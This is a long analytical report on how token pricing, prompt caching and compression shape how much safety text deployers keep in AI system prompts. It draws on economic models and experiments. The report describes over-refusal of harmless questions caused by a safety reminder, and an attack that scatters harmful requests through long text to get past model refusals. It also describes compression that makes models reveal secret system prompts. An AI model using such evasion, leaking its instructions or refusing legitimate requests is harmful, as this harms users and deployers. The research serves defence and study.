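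Rules can still change between sessions at little cost. If the shop updated its specification while a hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens each were open, storing them all again would cost about $4. Alternatively, the shop could let those conversations finish under the old rules.

Deployers can give Anthropic's recent models new system instructions partway through a conversation without invalidating the cache. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the deployer adds the new instruction after the latest messages instead of editing the system prompt. The earlier text stays identical, so the model reads it from the cache and processes only the addition. If the new instruction conflicts with the original system prompt, the new one takes precedence.

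If the shop's recall rule is 100 tokens long, keeping it in every cached prompt would cost $48 a month on Opus. Adding it only in the 1% of conversations that mention a heater, at the third of eight calls, would cost about $1.80. The shop would save about $46 a month, but its software might fail to detect that a customer is asking about a heater, and for most safety rules that looks like a bad trade.

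The late messages suit rules that the deployer couldn't have known at the start, such as a new restriction after suspicious activity. They have several limits:

- A message containing an instruction has to follow a user's message or a tool's result.
- Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore one that comes directly after a tool's result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions arriving through tools.
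- Editing or deleting one later breaks the cache from that point on. A trial feature provides reminders that disappear after the next user message without breaking the earlier cache.

Deployers can also withdraw a tool without invalidating the cache. If a conversation began to look fraudulent, the shop might want to take away the assistant's refund tool. Removing the tool from the list would invalidate the entire cache, but another of Anthropic's trial features lets the shop withdraw it from that point on without changing the list. OpenAI lets deployers restrict which of the listed tools a model may call.

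Changing where an instruction appears in a prompt can raise costs. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes an error in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different model providers. A version released on July 4, 2026 moved system messages from later in the conversation to the top of the prompt. The error affected people using Anthropic's Claude Code through one of Amazon's interfaces. Claude Code added such a message about every three turns, and each one now invalidated the cached conversation. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of text read from the cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold.

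The models still answered correctly and no error messages appeared. A manager who saw only the bill could easily have concluded that the prompts were too long, when the problem was their order. LiteLLM released a fix on July 10, but couldn't apply it to a second Amazon interface that accepts system instructions only at the top.

### How the providers differ

The multipliers in this table apply to each model's normal input price.

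| Provider | Storing text | Reusing it | Minimum length | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.25 or 2 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Fable 5.2 | 512 tokens on current models | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 1.25 or 2.5 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1,024 tokens | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Google | 1 | 0.1 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.05 on Gemini 4 | 4,096 tokens on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Up to 24 hours |
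| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0.02 | None listed | Usually hours to days |

Discounts have grown since OpenAI introduced automatic caching, which halved the price of repeated text. OpenAI's 12-hour caching option now suits deployers with light but steady traffic. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the repeated text in twelve calls spread over less than 12 hours would cost 3.05 times as much as in one uncached call, instead of 12 times.

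OpenAI turns caching on by default, but deployers can still miss the discount. On GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI places text from the "instructions" field after the conversation and charges full price for it on every request. A deployer who put a 2,000-token specification there would pay $4,000 per million calls on GPT-6.2 Sol. Putting the same text in the first developer message would reduce that to about $200 once the text is cached.

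A developer's report on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), describes tests on July 14 in which requests with the same long opening but different final messages never produced a cache hit. OpenAI now explains in its guide that automatic caching on these models may store a request only as a whole, and tells developers to mark the end of the shared text themselves. Without that mark, the shop might get the discount within each conversation but not across customers.

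Google's automatic caching is also on by default and has no storage fee. Most entries disappear before the 24-hour limit, and Google doesn't guarantee a cache hit. Deployers who want a guaranteed discount can create a cache explicitly and pay for storage by the hour. Google has listed storage for Gemini 3 Pro at $4.50 per million tokens per hour, or about $16 a month for a 5,000-token prompt. From January 12, 2027, Google Cloud will charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen.

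DeepSeek gives the largest discount in the table. Its V4.1 Flash model has replaced the V4 models priced earlier. Outside peak hours, it costs 1 yuan per million uncached input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones (TechNode, 2026). Both prices double at peak times. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a price comparison, lists them as $0.30 and $0.006. At $0.006, the shop's specification would cost $12 per million calls if every call hit the cache.

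DeepSeek's *Context Caching* says the system detects an opening shared by different conversations only after two requests have used it, so the discount starts with the third. For a small deployer, a cache that lasts for hours may be worth more than a slightly lower price.

Anthropic doesn't count cache hits against a deployer's rate limit, but OpenAI does. So caching wouldn't stop the shop's specification from pushing the shop over the limit on OpenAI's lowest tier.

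### Hit rates in real use

The actual discount depends on the hit rate, h, which is the share of prompt tokens that the deployer pays for at the read price. If it pays the write price for the rest, the average multiplier is

h × r + (1 − h) × w

On Opus with the five-minute cache, the deployer pays less than the full price whenever the hit rate exceeds about 21%. At a hit rate of 90%, the deployer pays 17% of the full price.

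Coding agents do better than that. *TraceLab* (2026) measured a hit rate of 95.7% across Claude and Codex sessions. At Opus's multipliers, that would mean paying about 10% of the full price. The rate was 97.5% for steps that followed a tool's result but 84.4% for steps that began with a person's message, because people sometimes think for longer than the cache lasts.

*RTP-LLM* (2026), from Alibaba, has the data closest to the shop's case. It covers seven days of a chat service, an internal coding agent and a customer service system, and reports cache hit rates of up to 80–90%. At 80%, a deployer on Opus would pay 29% of the full price, or about $5,600 a month for the shop's specification. The shop would probably pay less, because these rates also count new text, which can't be in the cache yet. The rules come near the start of the prompt, so if the shop has marked where they end, a request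 that matches any of the later conversation also matches the rules.

OpenAI describes one deployment where a model judged finished chats one at a time, with a cache hit rate of about 70%, and another where an agent held long conversations, with a rate above 90%. OpenAI offers both as illustrations, and their rates may be higher than average because both deployments followed its advice on arranging prompts. These figures don't show how many deployers arrange their prompts well.

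*Improving Hit Ratios in LLM Serving* (2026) calls raising the cache hit rate "a primary business concern" because uncached text can cost ten or more times as much as cached text. An engineer who needs to lower a bill can often save more by moving text that changes between requests to the end of the prompt than by deleting rules from the beginning.

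## How a deployer decides how much safety text to keep

A deployer that considered only its own costs would add safety text until the next token cost more than the harm it prevented that the deployer would have to pay for. That point depends on caching, the share of the harm the deployer pays for, and the work of writing and testing rules. No one has measured these trade-offs for system prompts. The evidence comes from economic theory and from studies of what firms spend to comply with other kinds of rules. It helps explain what deployers have reason to do, but it doesn't show what they do.

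### An illustrative model

The following model is an illustration with made-up inputs. On each call, the deployer pays for its safety tokens and for its share of whatever harm the rules fail to prevent:

cost per call = p × s + f × H × exp(−s ÷ t)

Here p is the price of one input token, s is the number of safety tokens, f is the borne share, and H is the average harm per call, in dollars, without safety rules. The number t is how many additional safety tokens it takes to remove about 63% of the remaining harm.

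One more token costs p and saves the deployer (f × H ÷ t) × exp(−s ÷ t). The saving shrinks as the text gets longer, and the deployer should stop when it equals the cost, which happens at

s* = t × ln(f × H ÷ (t × p))

If f × H is smaller than t × p, even the first token of safety text costs the deployer more than it saves, so the cheapest choice is to have none. Setting f to 1 gives the best length for society, because it counts all the harm, including harm that falls on people other than the deployer.

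Suppose t is 500 tokens, f is 0.2 and H is $0.05 per call, which could mean one $50,000 accident in every million calls. The table compares the full price on Opus 5.5, $4 per million tokens, with the cache-read price of $0.20.

| | At $4 per million tokens | At $0.20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tokens the deployer keeps | 805 | 2,303 |
| Best number for society | 1,609 | 3,107 |
| Shortfall | 805 | 805 |
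| Remaining harm per million calls, deployer's choice | $10,000 | $500 |
| Remaining harm per million calls, best for society | $2,000 | $100 |
| Excess harm per million calls | $8,000 | $400 |

The shortfall equals t × ln(1 ÷ f), which doesn't depend on the price. The excess harm equals t × p × (1 ÷ f − 1), so it falls in proportion to the price. A regulator who measured only how far prompts fell short of the ideal length would see no progress, even though the remaining harm had dropped by 95%. The deployer's bill for safety text also falls, from about $3,200 to $460 per million calls, even though the text nearly triples in length.

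When harms fall almost entirely on other people, the price can determine whether the deployer keeps any rules. If the deployer bore 2% of the harm instead of 20%, it would keep no safety text at $4 and about 1,150 tokens at $0.20. That drop in price would reduce harm from $50,000 to $5,000 per million calls.

### Why deployers bear only part of the harm

Economists call harm to someone outside the decision an externality. Courts can make the injurer pay for some of it, but *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes two ways this can fail. Some injurers never come before a court, and others do but can't pay. Both could happen with the hypothetical shop. A woman whose former husband got her address from the assistant may never find out how he got it. If she does and sues, the shop may not have enough money to compensate her.

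Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who can't pay in full for the harm they cause. A firm with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore bears at most 30% of the larger liability, even if victims always sue and win.

How much care a firm takes also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Shavell shows that a firm with very few assets then takes no care, and that richer firms take more. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. This gives firms a stronger incentive, because taking due care removes their liability entirely, and some will take it even though they couldn't pay for the whole harm.

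The same thing happens in the illustrative model. Suppose courts defined due care as the best length for society, and the deployer's only losses were damages. At $4, a deployer with a borne share of 0.2 would still choose to be negligent, because meeting the standard would cost it 0.64 cents per call, while keeping 805 tokens and risking damages would cost 0.52 cents. It would meet the standard if its borne share were above 1/e, or about 0.37. In practice, a court would probably look at how the assistant behaved rather than count tokens.

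Insurance doesn't always solve the problem. If Shavell's firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would go toward losses the firm would never have had to pay. Firms with few assets may therefore not buy insurance. A firm that does buy it will take proper care only if the insurer can check its precautions and base the premium on them.

A firm that is running out of money may care even less about liabilities it would face years later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that pressure to survive leads AI start-ups that are losing a lot of money to take too little care over unlikely disasters. The argument concerns companies developing the most advanced models, but a start-up deployer with six months of cash is in a similar position, since it may close before anyone sues.

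### Diminishing returns, unknown harm and long prompts

The illustration closely follows a standard model of spending on computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm deciding how many dollars, z, to spend on protecting some information. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing extra and S(z, v) if it spent z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack happens. The firm chooses z to maximise

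[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Extra spending always helps, but each dollar helps less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, including the one that gives the exponential curve used above, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would otherwise expect. The illustrative deployer stays within that limit. At the full price, its safety text costs 32% of the harm it would bear without rules, and at the cached price, less than 5%.

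Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. In one of their examples, where the potential loss L is $400,000, the firm spends money only if the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. A deployer could likewise decide to leave out rules that the model rarely follows, however carefully they are worded. At the full price in the illustration, the deployer makes no attempt to reduce a risk if t is above 2,500 tokens.

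The shortfall stays at 805 tokens only under the exponential curve. Gordon and Loeb's other family of curves has a longer tail, so the last bits of harm are harder to remove. With 1 ÷ (1 + s ÷ t) in place of exp(−s ÷ t), the deployer keeps 618 tokens at $4, when society would want 2,000, and 4,500 tokens at $0.20, when society would want 10,680. The shortfall is more than four times as large at the lower price. Excess harm still falls, from about $12,400 to $2,800 per million calls, but by a factor of about four instead of twenty. The finding that excess harm falls with price seems fairly reliable, but the size of the drop depends on a curve that no one has measured for safety instructions.

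Deployers also don't know H. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to work out how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed, and that the loss is also hard to estimate. In the illustration, a deployer that underestimates the harm by a factor of ten keeps no safety text at the full price but still keeps about 1,150 tokens at the cached price, so cheap tokens give some protection against bad estimates.

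Real deployers are more likely to judge one rule at a time. The shop's 100-token rule about addresses matters in perhaps one conversation in five thousand. With eight calls per conversation, the shop sends the rule 40,000 times for every conversation in which it matters, which costs $16 on Opus at full price and 80 cents with caching. Suppose that without the rule the assistant would reveal the address in that conversation, doing $1,000 of harm, of which the shop would bear 1%, or $10. Dropping the rule would then save the shop $6 at full price but lose it $9.20 with caching. Society would be better off with the rule in both cases.

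The model also leaves out the effect of long prompts on quality. If worse answers cost the deployer another $1 per million safety tokens, it would keep about 690 tokens at the full price, 1,410 at the cached price, and 1,500 if tokens were free. Once tokens are cheap, quality may limit the length of safety text more than price does. If additional rules also make the AI model less likely to follow the existing ones, as Marcovitz's arithmetic suggests, the best length is even shorter, for society as well as for the deployer.

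### The fixed cost of writing and testing rules

Writing the rules and checking that they work costs about the same whether the product handles a hundred calls a day or a million. If that cost is $10,000, the illustrative deployer's best specification pays for itself after 2.1 million calls at the full price, because it saves 0.48 cents per call compared with having no rules. At the cached price, it pays for itself after 1.06 million calls.

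The shop makes 2.4 million calls a month, so it recovers what it spent on the specification within a month, at either the full or the cached token price. A deployer with 100 calls a day would need 57 years at the full price and 29 at the cached price. Even if tokens were free, it would need 27 years. If the calculation included harm to everyone, the specification would pay for itself in less than seven years at the full price. Small deployers may therefore skip rules that are worth writing, and cheaper tokens will do little to change that. A free standard specification might help more, even if every company has to pay to cache its own copy.

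Testing can be the expensive part. *REGATTA* (2026), a system for testing companies' AI agents, needs up to 1,110 calls to a judge model and 150 calls to the agent for one set of 30 scenarios. Those calls would cost about $28 at 2.2 cents each, the price of the short Opus call in the earlier example. Extending *REGATTA* to a new field probably costs far more, because someone has to find the relevant rules, turn them into 25 testable obligations with citations, and check every citation.

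Tests of long tasks cost more to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one agent through a single software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a team may repeat such a test dozens of times while developing a product. Those benchmarks measure coding, but a safety test with equally long tasks would presumably cost a similar amount, and the deployer would have to repeat it after each important change to the prompt or model. Falling token prices may not make such tests cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising test costs burden small academic groups, and small deployers could have the same problem.

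Research on regulation offers some evidence that such costs are harder for small companies to bear. *Are we there yet?* (Sirur, Nurse and Webb, 2018), a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), found that large organisations generally considered compliance reasonable and achievable. Smaller ones with less focus on data protection struggled, partly because they didn't know how to put the law's qualitative recommendations into practice. A small deployer turning "protect customers' privacy" into instructions for a model faces much the same task. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that large firms can afford compliance teams for AI regulation, while small ones must hire consultants or build the expertise from scratch.

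The cost of complying with regulation isn't always large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews estimates that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised firms' production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%, even though they stored 26% less data. It describes the burden on small firms as the most reliable finding.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, however, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024) found that mid-sized firms spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. The researchers combined data on what workers in each occupation do with data on what firms pay them. The average firm spent 1.3% to 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance was defined. The share peaked at around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

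Trebbi and colleagues attribute the lower share at large firms to fixed costs, because a large firm can give the work to specialists. The smallest firms spend less because the law exempts them from many requirements. Their low spending doesn't show that they can write good safety rules cheaply, because an exemption doesn't make a small deployer's assistant less likely to leak an address. The study also doesn't separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, which is the part most like writing a first specification.

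High compliance costs can also encourage firms to do only what looks sufficient. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. These figures predate the Act's 2026 amendment. The paper argues that such costs, together with heavy fines, give companies a reason to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. For a deployer, the cheapest way to do that could be a long, untested specification, since caching would make the extra text cost very little.

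### Competing deployers and a shared provider

The deployer in the illustration has no competitors, and its provider does nothing but set a price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four stages:

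1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone tries to maximise profit, and Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last stage. Only the firms pay for accidents, through penalties or a damaged reputation. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the fee, is

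a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of safety-training examples the firm adds, and n is the number from the provider. The cost a is what the firm would still pay with a perfectly trained model, and b is the cost added when the model has only baseline training. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help a travel agency less than the agency's own examples do. The exponent β describes how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

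Each firm wants the total, k + n^ρ, to reach at least

k_m = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where λ is the cost of one example and A is the amount by which the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls. If the provider has already done that much, the firm adds nothing.

Competition can make firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers, but the industry doesn't, because they only move from one firm to another. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. If β is 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise combined profit.

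Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer, because each firm sells less and so has less reason to invest. Firms may also invest less than would maximise the sum of their profits and consumers' gains from buying the product. This happens in the same five-firm example, but if the firms' products are more alike, at 0.7 on the scale, they invest too much by the same measure. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including it doesn't always raise the ideal level of safety, because safer products sell more and some accidents happen however good the training is.

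The provider may invest too little in safety training. The training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit because each firm keeps some of its own gain when bargaining over the fee. Suppose the five firms still do some training of their own, both sides have equal bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. The provider then does 25% of the safety training that would maximise combined profit if it charges subscription fees, and about 18% if it charges per-token fees. The firms make up the difference, so their products are no less safe, but five firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the provider does so much training that the firms add none, its decision alone determines how safe the products are.

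Subscription fees work better in this model because they discourage sales less. A per-token fee above the cost of computing makes each sale more expensive, so firms sell less and use the AI model less. Under Tsoy's version of a subscription, the firm pays for computing at cost plus a fixed sum that doesn't depend on its sales. This leaves more profit to share, and the provider earns more from making its AI model safer.

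Tsoy then examines ways a regulator might raise safety, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below what they would do anyway. A higher standard raises safety and never causes the provider to invest less, but a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the model. Audits that hold the provider to a minimum never reduce total safety. A moderate requirement on the provider raises the industry's combined profit if the firms still do some training themselves, because the provider had been doing too little. If the requirement is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

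Fines for accidents raise b. If β is 1, doubling b increases the firms' target for safety training by 41%, but fines also reduce profits and could slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety and profits at the regulator's expense. They work best when they go to whoever does the last of the training, which is the firms if they add any and the provider if they don't. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms.

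Tsoy's results don't apply directly to system prompts, because safety in Tsoy's model is a one-off investment in training that doesn't make the product less useful. A larger market then justifies more safety work, since each firm can spread the cost over more sales. A deployer pays for safety text on every call, so doubling the number of calls doubles both the token bill and the harm, and the best length for the text stays the same. The number of calls matters only for the fixed cost of writing and testing the text.

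Competition should have the same effect here where customers notice accidents. If a leaked address drives shoppers to a rival, the lost sales increase the share of the harm that the shop bears, even though the rival gains those sales. Fines would also increase that share. In the illustration, doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 350 tokens of safety text.

The type of fee affects prompts more directly than it affects training. The price p includes the provider's mark-up on each token. If half the $4 price were mark-up and the provider charged it as a fixed subscription instead, the illustrative deployer would also keep about 350 more tokens of safety text. This effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model, which fixes the number of tokens per sale.

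### When a minimum standard lowers safety

Tsoy's finding that minimum standards never reduce safety contradicts an earlier model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study one company that creates a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. The companies first agree how to share the revenue. The creator then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

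In the simplest example, the revenue and cost coefficients are all 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, safety reaches 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, the creator can contribute nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard alone. Safety falls to 0.49, the creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

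The drop in safety is small here because the standard is so close to what the companies would have done anyway. With the same equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every way of sharing the revenue, there is some weak standard that reduces safety, provided that each company gets some of the revenue.

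Requirements on both companies can work much better. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to this on their own, but each would then have gained by cutting its contribution. Regulation makes the agreement credible, which may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' model, which has a simpler cost curve and lacks competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on revenue shares before the creator invests, so the creator keeps its share even if it contributes nothing. In Tsoy's game, the provider invests before bargaining and earns a lower fee for a less safe model.

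Most deployers aren't in either position, because they pay list prices and don't bargain. A provider that neglected safety could still lose them to a competitor, which is closer to Tsoy's version. But if a law required every deployer to include certain safety instructions, providers might feel less need to train the same behaviour into their models, as the creator does in Laufer and colleagues' version. Deployers would then pay on every call for protection they used to get from training.

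### How much of this anyone has observed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the victims are third parties, such as people who appear in fake intimate images made without their consent. Competition may make this worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

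This view of competition is more pessimistic than Tsoy's, but the two are compatible. Tsoy's firms compete to avoid accidents that they themselves pay for, while the review mostly covers harms to other people and races to release new models. Competition might well strengthen the shop's refund rule but not its address rule.

According to the review, it is also unclear whether existing liability law can deal with AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. If the shop can't predict whether a court would blame it or its provider for a leaked address, it can't calculate f, the share it would bear, and two similar shops could reasonably make very different guesses.

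There is less evidence about what companies do. The review found little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because few organisations report incidents, and it calls for more research on safeguards at small and medium-sized companies. Policymakers also have limited information about how deployers test and monitor their systems. A deployer could estimate t for its own product by removing rules one at a time and testing the assistant after each removal. Estimating H would be harder because the deployer would need a record of accidents that includes those nobody complained about.

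## Shortened prompts: what is cut and what it does to behaviour

A deployer can shorten a prompt by deleting rules, rewording them, or running software that selects what to drop. Some of these cuts seem harmless, but others make a model stop following rules that the deployer believes are still in force. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on model behaviour, which can't show how often deployers make such cuts or whether price is the reason.

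### Advice and practice

AWS recommends the shortest system prompt that still gets tasks done. It calls the system prompt the largest fixed cost of each call and treats shortening as regular maintenance, telling teams to review their cumulative savings every month. It also recommends cutting each tool's description to a name, one sentence and a short list of parameters. The guidance doesn't mention safety rules, but the text that AWS recommends shortening is likely to contain some. For example, the description of the shop's refund tool might say that refunds above $200 need a human's approval. An editor who cuts this to "issues a refund to a customer" for brevity would also remove a safety rule.

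Careful hand editing can shorten a prompt without dropping any rule. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) rewrites engineering constraints in a denser form intended to keep their full meaning, and reports cutting the whole prompt's length by about 25 to 30%.

Software may produce much larger savings. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the developer's own machine and rewrites prompts before they go to a paid model. It estimates that a typical coding agent's system prompt could be cut from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens down to about 400 without losing the instructions that matter. The small model is told to keep file paths, variable names, error messages and numbers word for word, but it isn't told to do the same for prohibitions. In the shop's refund rule, that instruction would protect "$200", but "never" would survive only if the small model treated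 it as important. The system abandons the compression if quality drops too far on a set of test tasks, but this check protects a rule only if one of those tasks depends on it.

The UK's environment department, Defra, tried automatic compression in early 2025 because its token costs grow as it uses AI more widely. Defra's *Token optimisation* compares two kinds of prompt compression, in which software removes seemingly unimportant words. "Caveman" compression deletes common words such as articles and prepositions, while LLMLingua-2 uses a trained model to choose what to delete. Answers from the cruder caveman method scored higher on METEOR, a measure of textual similarity, at 0.54 compared with 0.47 for LLMLingua-2.

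Both methods worked better in an "Oreo" arrangement, which leaves the system instructions and the user's question intact and compresses only the material between them. Instructions need this protection. For example, removing the prepositions from the shop's refund rule turns "no refunds over $200 without approval" into "no refunds $200 approval".

Defra tested only ten prompts on one model, GPT-4, and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the trial is weak evidence about quality and no evidence about safety. In the trial, GPT-4 wrote longer answers to compressed prompts, which offset part of the saving. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) includes the same effect in its model of output length.

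For a deployer that uses caching, longer answers could easily cost more than the compression saves. Cutting 600 tokens from the shop's specification saves about a hundredth of a cent per call on Opus 5.5 at the cached price, and six extra output tokens would cancel that saving. At the full input price, it would take 120 extra output tokens to cancel the saving.

### What published and leaked prompts show

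The 407 system prompts collected by Patsakis and colleagues give little sign that deployers are steadily cutting instructions to save money. If they were, prompts should be getting shorter. The collection includes the dated system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat assistants, from July 2024 to May 2026, and these have grown. The Sonnet prompt gained an average of 362 words per release over 12 releases, and the Opus prompt gained an average of 585 over nine.

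These averages don't show how much text was deleted. The typical Sonnet release added or removed about 1,300 words in total, so roughly 480 words disappeared even as the prompt grew. Many of those were reworded rather than cut, since the count treats a replaced word as one removed and one added. But a safety rule could also have been deleted without the prompt getting any shorter.

The direction of the growth is also more reliable than its size. Eleven increases of 362 words would add up to almost 4,000 words, but the published prompt for Sonnet 4.6 has only 2,882. The two counts probably measure length differently.

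For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues could compare the published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, with about 35% on safety policy. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 9% on safety policy and 57% on tools. The leaked prompts therefore had more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,060, but it made up a smaller share because they also had so much text on tools. Tool text may also explain the 5% average for the whole collection. A low share of safety text is therefore poor evidence that anyone cut safety rules.

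The collection doesn't rule out cost-cutting either. Of its 407 prompts, 376 are leaks or reconstructions, and some may be incomplete. The software that sorted the text was right about only four of the six safety-policy paragraphs checked. The collection also has no data on what anyone paid for tokens.

It also over-represents companies with unusual incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote more than half of the prompts. They run their own models, so they pay for computing rather than list prices, and a safety failure in a famous chatbot would badly damage them. The deployer most likely to cut rules to save money is a small firm with thin margins, whose prompt few people would try to leak. Prompts don't always grow even at Anthropic, which removed most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models.

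### Removing a safety reminder

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with and without a safety instruction as part of a larger study of hidden harmful requests, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split 100 harmful requests into fragments, scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked a neutral question that required the model to put them together. A second model judged the answers, counting a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request.

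When a harmful request appeared whole, 15 models on average responded safely 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the length of the text. When the models had to piece the request together, the average fell to between 40% and 60%.

Fu and colleagues then used a system prompt to ask three of the models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. They also tested the prompt on 100 harmless but sensitive questions.

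| Model | Safe responses to hidden requests, without and with the reminder | Harmless questions refused, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68%, 97% | 4.7%, 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20%, 76% | 3.3%, 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 99% | 2.3%, 13.3% |

Deleting this reminder would greatly weaken protection against hidden harmful requests. It would probably matter much less for harmful requests that users state openly, because the models already refuse nearly all of them. The effect of a cut therefore depends on how much the model's training already covers. The shop's $200 refund limit is an extreme case, because general safety training could not include it.

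The last column shows a legitimate reason for a deployer to remove the reminder. On GPT-5.2, the reminder prevented about 22 unsafe answers per hundred attacks but caused 11 wrongful refusals per hundred sensitive questions. If a wrongful refusal were as bad as an unsafe answer, the reminder would be worthwhile only if attacks were at least half as common as sensitive questions, which is unlikely in a shop. If an unsafe answer were a hundred times as bad, one attack for every 200 sensitive questions would be enough to justify keeping the reminder.

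Longer safety text can make this trade-off worse. *SafeManip* (2026) tested a robot-control model with its normal instructions, a short prompt telling it to act conservatively, and a longer prompt listing specific safety constraints. With normal instructions, the robot completed 43.9% of its tasks and committed safety violations in 71.8% of its attempts. The short prompt reduced these figures to 26.4% and 69.4%, and the long one to 6.9% and 65.1%. With the long prompt, the robot therefore completed far fewer tasks but was only slightly safer. *SafeManip* presents this as an exploratory result that may depend on how the robot model was trained, so it is weak evidence about chat assistants.

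### Compression inside the model

Some compression methods leave the text of the prompt unchanged. Key-value cache compression saves memory by discarding some of the model's stored keys and values, whereas prompt caching reuses them all unchanged. The company hosting the model needs less hardware, and the deployer's logs still contain every rule.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five such methods on two small models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt had two parts: an order not to reveal the instructions and a directive about how to answer, such as which language to use. The researchers compressed the system prompt, then either gave the model a normal task or asked it to repeat its instructions.

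When the secrecy order came first, the models mostly kept following the directive even under heavy compression, but they began to reveal their instructions. When the secrecy order came last, they followed the directive much less reliably. One compression method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, so it discards most of the early rules before the later ones. If the shop's host used it, the assistant could lose the refund limit simply because it appeared near the top of the specification.

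The leaks were worst at intermediate levels of compression. At higher levels, the models retained too little of the prompt to repeat it. Testing only at the highest level would therefore understate how prone the models were to leaking.

Chen and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage. One is to mark a few essential words that the software may not discard. The other is to remove the same fraction of each instruction. If instruction X has n_X tokens and the software keeps b_X of them, and likewise for instruction Y, the rule is

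b_X ÷ n_X = b_Y ÷ n_Y

The benefit is the average of the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At compression levels from 40% to 70%, the two fixes improved StreamingLLM by 0.17 to 0.22. The gains for the other four methods ranged from almost nothing to 0.12. The experiments don't show which commercial hosts use any of these methods, and a deployer may only be able to find out by asking.

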